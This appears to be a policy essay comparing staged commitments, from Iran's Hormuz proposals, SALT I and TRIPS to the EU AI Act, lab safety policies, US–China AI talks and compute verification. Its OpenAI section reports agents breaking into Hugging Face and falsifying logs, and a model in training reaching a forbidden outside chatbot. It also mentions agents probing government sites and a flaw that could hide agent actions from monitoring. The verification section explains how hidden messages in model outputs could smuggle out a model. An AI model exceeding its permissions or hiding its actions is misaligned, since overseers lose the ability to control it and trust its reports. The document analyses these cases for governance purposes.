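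Iran's proposals show that a shorter timetable may not settle a dispute over who acts first. In August it offered a seven-day plan in which the United States would meet its conditions first, the Strait of Hormuz would open on the sixth day and talks would resume on the seventh. By October an Iranian official was willing to reopen the strait in four days, Business Today reported. On 1 November the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced a two-day version, according to Africanews' *Iran proposes two-day plan to reopen Strait of Hormuz* (2026). He later said that even two hours would do. Every version still required the United States to act first, so the two sides came no closer to agreeing on the order.

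In an interview published on 20 November, Araghchi said that the memorandum was no longer on the table, Sada El-Balad reported. He added that the two-day plan still stood and that Washington had not replied. The Hezbollah-affiliated Al-Ahed News gave a fuller account in *Araghchi*, reporting that he said the American commitments in the memorandum could still be the basis of a final deal. He also insisted that the enriched uranium stay in Iran. The memorandum's minimum, dilution on site, would have allowed that.

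Inspectors' access is still the harder problem, and European diplomats call it a minimum requirement for a breakthrough. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). An editorial hostile to Iran, The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), lists earlier reasons for refusing access, including the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and the fear that inspectors' information would help an attacker choose targets. Because the reasons keep changing, answering one may not bring access. But the fear about targets is hard to dismiss when two countries have bombed the sites.

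A Qatari official said on 1 December that contacts to revive the US-Iran talks were continuing, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The two governments had still not agreed on how to reopen the strait.

### SALT I: a freeze on launchers while warheads multiplied

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze each side's launchers for long-range missiles for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and 656 on submarines. The Soviet Union had, or was building, more of both. The agreement did not cover bombers or limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

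The United States began fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target in 1970. By the late 1970s it had put three on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. The Soviet Union first tested land-based missiles of this kind in 1973, and by the mid-1980s it had installed them in 818 silos, with four to ten warheads on each missile.

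| Launchers | Number | Separate targets with one per missile | Separate targets after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, on land | 1,054 | 1,054 | about 2,150 |
| American, on submarines | 656 | 656 | about 5,100 |
| Soviet, refitted silos only | 818 | 818 | about 5,800 |

The American missile force could therefore threaten about four times as many targets as before, without a single extra launcher.

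The agreement expired on 3 October 1977. Shortly before, each government announced that it would keep to the limits while the talks continued. The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, but the US Senate never voted on it. Both broadly respected the limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them, so the five-year freeze lasted about fourteen years. The two sides first agreed to cap their total strategic warheads in the START treaty of 1991.

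In 1972 the American negotiators tried to use the five-year term to press for a fuller agreement. They stated that without one in that time, the United States might have grounds to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, which the two leaders signed on the same day as the five-year agreement. The five years passed without a fuller agreement, and the United States stayed in the treaty. Leaving would have hurt its own interests, so the threat was never very credible.

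Each side had a reason to leave warheads out. The United States was several years ahead in the technology and had no plans to build more launchers. The Soviet Union did not want to accept a permanent American lead, and its larger missiles could eventually carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the negotiation for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what such missiles would mean.

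The delay also made it harder to agree on the missing limit on multiple warheads. Before 1973, a ban on testing them might have kept them out of the Soviet land-based force, and each side could have monitored the other's tests from outside its territory. By 1977 both sides had hundreds of missiles with multiple warheads in service, and from a distance these can look much like missiles with one.

Still, refusing to extend in 1977 would probably not have helped. The Soviet Union had been adding more than 200 land-based launchers a year in the late 1960s, and without the freeze it might have built more silos and put multiple-warhead missiles in those too. The parties had a better opportunity in 1972, when they could have agreed to stop testing while they negotiated.

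### Patents in the poorest countries: an exemption until 2034

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires members to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks. It gave the least developed countries until 1 January 2006 to apply most of its rules. They still had to treat foreigners no worse than their own citizens and not favour one foreign country over another.

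| Decision | New deadline | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | 1 July 2013 | 7.5 years |
| June 2013 | 1 July 2021 | 8 years |
| June 2021 | 1 July 2034 | 13 years |

A separate exemption for medicines now runs to 2033. The original ten-year period will end in 2034, after more than 38 years, unless the members extend it again.

The members asked for less with each extension. In 2005 the least developed countries had to report what technical help they needed, and they could not weaken the protection they already gave. In 2013 the members replaced the second condition with a statement that these countries were determined to preserve their progress. The agreement also requires the members to grant an extension when one of these countries makes a properly reasoned request.

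The delay in TRIPS gives poor countries time to build what the agreement calls a "viable technological base". Nobody has defined how to measure one, so no certifier could confirm that a country has one. A country loses the exemption when it leaves the UN's list of least developed countries, which is based on income, health, education and economic vulnerability. Each country therefore has its own trigger, but the TRIPS negotiators did not design it to test readiness for patent law.

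These extensions have largely replaced completion, but they are not necessarily a mistake. Bangladesh used the exemption to build an industry that makes cheap copies of patented medicines. Richer members lose little, because the poorest countries account for only about 1% of world trade. Some of the poorest countries, including several in French-speaking Africa, grant patents anyway under a regional agreement. If the members now think a country should apply the rules only after it leaves the poorest group, they could write that down and stop setting dates. The least developed countries asked for this in 2013, but the richer members agreed only to another fixed term.

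### Signs that an extension helps or replaces completion

Only one of these four cases reached its final stage by way of extensions, so what follows is inference from very little evidence.

The most useful sign is probably whether both parties would be better off in the final stage. Iran and the United States both disliked the interim stage in 2014. By contrast, the superpowers could each accept the launcher freeze, and the poorest countries had strong reasons to keep their exemption.

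A shrinking list of disputed points is also encouraging, if the parties wrote the list beforehand. The Iran negotiators went from arguing about the whole enrichment programme to arguing about a few clauses. TRIPS had no such list. In 2026 the two governments were still disputing which step came first when their time ran out.

Another good sign is when the parties use an extension to limit whatever is growing outside the agreement, as they did with Iran's centrifuge research. Under SALT I, the parties instead renewed the old limit after most of the competition had moved to warheads. If conditions weaken with each renewal, as they did under TRIPS, the parties have probably stopped expecting to finish.

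The length of an extension is a weaker guide. The last three extensions of the Iran talks lasted a week or less, while those under TRIPS grew from 7.5 years to 13. But the second Iran extension was longer than the first, so anyone judging by length alone would have given up on the talks eight months before they succeeded. Short extensions may also be a result of nearly finishing rather than a cause, in which case setting short extensions will not help parties who are far apart.

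Bad signs can also be misleading. The IRA missed two target dates but disarmed in 2005. When the signs are mixed, a short extension that limits growth outside the agreement does less harm than a long extension or a refusal, provided that the interim stage is still worth having and the parties have agreed what they will do if the next date is missed too.

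## Judging the staged commitments already made about AI

Governments and companies have put off several obligations about AI, some more than once. The questions for each are what they deferred, what finding ends the deferral, who makes that finding, and what has happened since.

### The EU AI Act: duties that were to wait for standards

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone software for areas such as hiring, education and policing, or safety components in products such as machinery or lifts. Providers must manage the risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Under the original timetable, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to meet these duties from 2 August 2026.

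Technical standards were supposed to turn these general duties into engineering requirements. If a company follows an official "harmonised" standard, the law presumes it complies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that they missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025.

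In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president, wanted standards, specifications and guidelines in place first. Under the proposal, the duties would begin a set period after the Commission decided that enough of this support was available, with a latest start date in case it never did.

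| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the finding, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the finding, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and the member states' governments dropped the finding and kept the long-stop dates. They wanted companies to know in advance when the duties would begin, and no one could know when the Commission would make its decision. They were also in a hurry, because the first duties would begin automatically on 2 August 2026 unless they changed the law by then. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* notes that legislators gave this part of the package priority because of that deadline.

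The choice probably made little difference to the timing. Under the Commission's version, a finding could only have brought the start forward, and for stand-alone systems it would have had to come before 2 June 2027. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The committees draft the standards in parallel and may finish several together, so the number published is a poor guide to how much work remains. Still, the bodies involved had already missed two deadlines and would have had to work quickly to make a finding possible by June 2027.

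Fixed dates also changed the incentives. The high-risk duties are a tightening stage, and companies that will have to meet them help to write the standards. Slow drafting could have delayed the duties by months under the Commission's plan, but under the final law it gains those companies nothing unless legislators agree to move the dates again.

It is less clear whether the missing standards justified the delay. The Act does not make standards a condition of compliance. Without them, the hiring-software company would have had to find its own way to show that it met the law, at greater cost and with less confidence that a regulator would agree. Regulators were not ready either. Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), said in October that member states were still setting up the authorities that will supervise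 the market.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are evidence on the other side. They have applied since August 2025, although the Commission has not requested standards for them. It relies instead on a code of practice, which explains how to comply but does not carry the presumption of compliance that standards do. The Commission might have been able to issue a similar code for high-risk systems, although these are much more varied. TRT World also mentions lobbying by large technology companies and concerns from Washington, so the lack of standards was not the only pressure for delay.

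Some effects of the sixteen-month delay will outlast it. Under the Act's transitional rule, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore extends the exemption to most systems first sold during those sixteen months. Hiring software first sold in early 2027, for example, would have been covered under the original timetable, but may now be exempt for as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design.

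Companies do know more about what is coming. On 19 May 2026, the same week the dates moved, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The draft covers cases as specific as a gas appliance whose failure could produce carbon monoxide. If most of the standards are still missing in mid-2027, a second request for more time is likely, and legislators will no longer be able to say that companies had little warning.

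### Anthropic: a pause that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels according to how much harm they could do, and required stronger safeguards at each level. It described the safeguards for level 3, which covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. It did not yet define level 4, but Anthropic promised to do so before training models that had reached level 3. If a model's abilities exceeded what the existing safeguards could handle, the company would pause training until the safeguards were sufficient.

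Leaving level 4 open was reasonable, since nobody knew in 2023 what such a model would be able to do. A finding about a model's capabilities triggered the stricter safeguards, and Anthropic made that finding itself. In May 2025 it applied the level-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This standard of proof favoured caution, since the safeguards could tighten without anyone proving that the model was dangerous. But a company that sets its own requirements can also weaken them shortly before they apply, as Anthropic did that same month when it narrowed the level-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

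Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. It may continue if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old rule, it publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards it plans to build, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

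Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states. Critics replied that the pause was the policy's central promise. The newsletter Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Another worry was that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever reaching a point at which Anthropic had to stop.

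Both sides have a case. Stopping alone may achieve little, and a promise that the company would break under pressure is worth less than it seems. But the new rule requires a pause only when a company is well ahead, which is also when a pause harms it least, and the company itself judges how far ahead it is. If two developers are level and both adopt the rule, neither has to pause, because neither has a significant lead, even if each would gladly stop if the other did. A developer that is behind never has to pause.

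OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a related clause since April 2025. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025) reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders can at least see the rival's release that this clause depends on, whereas the size of a company's lead is an estimate. But OpenAI still decides whether the rival's safeguards are "comparable".

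### OpenAI: pauses that ended on its own finding

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, gave a second reason to slow down: the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability.

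OpenAI brought in stricter rules while it was still unsure whether Astra met the threshold, as Anthropic did with its level 3. OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and concluded only on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold.

OpenAI paused three kinds of work that summer and autumn. The first two involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

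| What OpenAI paused | What had to come first | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hardening and attack-testing the research environments, wider monitoring | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations to assess behaviour, validate safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
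| Training of its most capable models | Confidence that it had additional safeguards | 1 October |

*Alignment* here means that a model behaves as its developers intend and responds to human oversight. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the first two sets of conditions and described substantial work towards meeting them. Code written by models now had to run in stronger isolation from the internet. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. By the company's account, the changes also brought great cost and delays to research, so these were real pauses.

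The restart of the largest run is harder to assess. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted it after new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. It also reports that when OpenAI placed tempting targets around a difficult hacking task, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These results bear on alignment, but the held-back run was meant to train future versions of Astra, whose behaviour might differ. OpenAI did not specify how much evidence of alignment it had needed, so outsiders can't tell whether it met a standard set beforehand.

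In August OpenAI said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It used a gap in its environment's filtering of internet addresses to consult an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours, because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen.

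The incident did little harm, and the model never identified the person. But it shows that confirming a safeguard is in place does not confirm that it works. OpenAI had the monitoring it promised in August, and the monitoring detected the problem, but nobody had made sure that detecting it would stop the run.

The third pause lasted eleven days, so it began on the day of the incident. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according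 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also blocked the route used in the September incident at two independent layers, each sufficient on its own.

OpenAI's stated condition was therefore met, but only OpenAI could judge whether it was. A company that promises to resume when it feels confident has committed to little more than the seller in UNIDROIT's example, who sells only if he decides to. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could have examined the evidence in time to object.

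Outside evaluators did see part of the system. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The fixes may have worked, but an independent certifier would have had to check them before training resumed.

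### Pledges to set thresholds and admit outsiders

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This later obligation was severe, but each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them.

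Publishing a safety policy, the part of the commitments with a deadline and a visible product, went fairly well. In its 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, when the number of signatories had grown to twenty. It is harder to confirm that a policy's threshold would ever stop a company than that the policy was published. Anthropic was one of the original signatories, and the 2026 revision of its policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for companies without a lead. The commitments are voluntary, and no body is responsible for ruling on such a conflict.

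In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

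Neither pledge makes a staged agreement by itself. An evaluator becomes a certifier only if a later step has to wait for its finding. If an embedded team at Anthropic reported that a model's safeguards were inadequate, the company could publish the report, delay the model or carry on. A bad audit under the White House accord would not legally require a company to stop either. The pledges could still be valuable, because METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI found weaknesses the company had not fixed. But a drafter should not count them as verification until the companies have said what an adverse finding would prevent them from doing and whether the evaluators may return to check the repairs.

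Readers can therefore learn more from the evaluators' and auditors' contracts than from their names. The most useful terms specify who pays them, whether they may publish without the company's approval, and whether they see a model before or after the company decides to release it.

### The United States and China: talks without a limit on development

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but it changed its mind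 in spring 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. It did produce the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a channel for reporting incidents. China's statement mentioned the channel and a November meeting, so both governments had put the channel in writing.

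The US and China left the channel's working rules for later. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to discuss protocols next, so that the two sides could agree on the leading dangers. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that three things would have to come first: each government would need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and technical staff would have to run the system. If an American company does not report that one of its agents has entered a Chinese network, Washington has nothing to pass on, however good the channel is. The channel's first use would therefore be better evidence of progress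 than its opening.

On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China objected, and the dispute that had derailed the talks in 2024 had reopened by the time Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

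The most widely reported result of that meeting exists only as a spoken account. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The nearest Chinese wording is in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, which reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's description, but it does not mention military decisions and states an aim rather than an agreement.

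The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports two descriptions of the understanding from Bessent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation" should be launched without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Neither defines what human involvement means. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in ten seconds has been involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

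By the beginning of December 2026, the two governments had not agreed to any limit on developing AI or promised one for a later stage, so neither will have broken its word if the talks never lead to a limit. They have a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but no deferred commitment with a trigger that a certifier could examine.

Trump has given reasons to expect slow progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want the two countries to open their AI work to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations could bear, though he said that talking could build confidence. Two months later,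 according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump spoke of establishing safeguards together with China but added, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred name for AI, which stands for "super intelligence".

The presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Writing down the November understanding would be a small step, requiring no inspectors or new technology. If the two governments could not agree on a sentence about which military decisions need a human, they would be unlikely to agree on a limit that one side has to let the other check.

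## Checking what can be verified about AI, and when

The next stage of an AI agreement might depend on verifying where the chips are, how much computation a training run used, what a data centre is running, what research is under way, what a model can do, or whether a more capable system would be safe. Claims about chips are the easiest to check because inspectors can count the chips. Research is harder to check because an idea for a better training method may exist only in a few files on a laptop, and there is no accepted test for safety.

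*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. It counts physical inspection, power monitoring and cloud companies' records as deployable now. Meters built into chips, proof of training, and off-switches that stop a chip when its licence lapses still need research. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work, so secret projects may be further ahead. The deployable methods mostly suit a government supervising companies on its own territory. Astria, for example, could put little trust in billing records kept by companies that answer to Belmark's government.

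### Where the chips are

In the simplest method, each state declares its data centres and enters every AI chip in a register. Inspectors visit, count the chips and compare a random sample with the register. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone is removing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that states could set up the register and start the counts within a year, and set up jointly monitored exits within two years. New chips are easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips and inspectors can follow each new chip from the plant.

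A chip could also report its location. A server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow this down. A chip can seem farther away by delaying its answer, but it can't seem closer than it is. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can install it in a device somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state.

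Neither method finds a site that a state never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators can detect most undeclared sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

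The estimate rests on a single analysis of satellite images, in which software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to show the size at which detection stops working, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state hides its sites, even those with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection.

Whether this matters depends on the compute cap. Published proposals set caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, a hidden site would reach them in these times:

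| Compute cap (FLOP) | Site with 1,000 chips | Site with 10,000 chips | Site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Satellites that can find sites of 10,000 chips give good protection against violations of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap, but very little for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site too small for them to detect could exceed in a month.

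Sales records set a rough limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, which would still be enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

### How much computation a training run used

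Regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for training computation and have had no independent technical way to check them. A meter on the chip could provide such a check. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed for debugging and are poorly protected against an owner who wants to falsify them.

Engineers have proposed two stronger designs. One places thousands of tiny meters across the chip, each able to stop part of it when an allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that meters this small would leave enough room for tamper protection. The other seals the chip in a case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. If anyone opens the case, the processor erases its secret keys and can disable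 the chip. Neither design has a working prototype.

A verifier can instead check the training run itself. The developer regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers it has learned so far, along with a record of the data used. The verifier picks some of the intervals between saves, repeats the calculations in a data centre both sides trust, and checks that they lead to the next saved weights. If a developer had forged 50 of 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 at random would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one forgery. But these methods are not yet provably secure, and rival governments have no data centre they both trust.

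A true record of one run also doesn't show that there were no others, so the verifier has to account for the rest of the chips' time. Suppose Belmark has 10,000 chips and inspectors can explain 80% of what they did in a month. The unexplained 20% could amount to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to break a cap of 10²⁴ but not one of 10²⁵. A developer could also hide other work by claiming it was repeated calculation, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may actually take 1.5 × 10²⁵.

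### What a data centre is running

Most rules would need to distinguish training from *inference* (running a finished model to answer users). The two tend to use power and networks differently. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training correctly 95% of the time, but the operators were not trying to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could make training look like inference by accepting perhaps a 20% loss of speed. Power readings alone are even less reliable, because climate models and cryptocurrency mining also draw large amounts of power steadily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power readings mistake other work for training.

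Temporary access would make these readings more useful. Inspectors could read the code once while recording the site's power use and network traffic. Later, they would need only the readings and would ask to see the code again if the pattern changed.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between chips. Technicians would divide the chips into groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Slow links can carry text answers to users, but large training runs need chips to exchange much more data. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could be ready within a year. The main risk is that developers are learning to train over slow links. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those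 models are small by current standards, but a limit that works when the accord begins may not work five years later.

### Recording all the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking everything that enters or leaves a cluster, a large group of connected chips. The method depends on a gateway between the cluster and the outside world.

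1. Inspectors confirm that the cluster has no other connection, so all traffic has to pass through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's address label where the operator could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
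3. It computes a *hash*, a short code that works like a fingerprint, for each batch of data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical cables, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the original data. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that they match and repeats the computation without showing the data to the verifier.

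If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The gateway also does not need a processor that both sides trust, which is an advantage because rivals would find it hard to prove that a shared chip had no hidden flaw.

The gateway can't show, however, that nobody did forbidden work inside the cluster. It is meant to stop the results from getting out, and it does that only partly. Small variations in a language model's answers can carry a hidden message of about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). At 2,000 tokens a second on each of 200,000 chips, an operator could send out 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is serving users and that the operator controls every answer. Developers could largely close this gap by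 making models give exactly the same answer when someone repeats a computation, which some models can already do.

Much smaller leaks could matter too. An operator could send out about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at a normal rate. That is far too little to send a trained model, but it might be enough to send the result of a secret experiment, since telling colleagues which of ten training methods worked best takes only four bits.

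Inspectors would also have to rule out radio signals and messages sent through the power supply. Even with a perfect record of traffic, they would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete design on hardware.

### What research is under way

Because better algorithms weaken a fixed compute cap, an agreement may also have to restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on certain research. It also reports the strongest evidence against such a ban, which is that developers produced about half of the new algorithms used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher considers groups of chips that small effectively undetectable.

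Researchers often need larger experiments to find out which ideas work at full scale, and those are easier to notice. Scher also thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people are capable of advancing the most powerful systems. Inspectors could interview them, and auditors could work permanently inside known AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. If both sides trusted it, an AI system could search the companies' code for forbidden work and report only what it finds.

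Informants are probably the best way to find secret projects, because they can expose even those without a visible building or a large power supply. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant in a secret state programme would take much greater risks than a bank employee, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the informant's family as well.

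These methods depend on people knowing what is going on. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and so will have fewer potential informants. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring researchers.

### What a model can do

To evaluate a rival's model, inspectors have to know that they have the right model, keep its weights and their own questions secret, and use tests that reveal what it can do.

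They could solve the first two problems with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that even the chip's owner should not be able to see into. Both sides approve the test program. The protected area loads the model, computes a hash of its weights and code, runs the tests and releases only the agreed results. Later, the chips serving users compute the same hash. If the two hashes match, users are getting the model that the inspectors tested. Any change to the model changes the hash, so a developer who modifies it after testing would have to repeat the tests or prove that the change was small.

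Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory but doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined state. Scale is another obstacle because the largest training runs use thousands of AI chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the protection did not yet extend across several.

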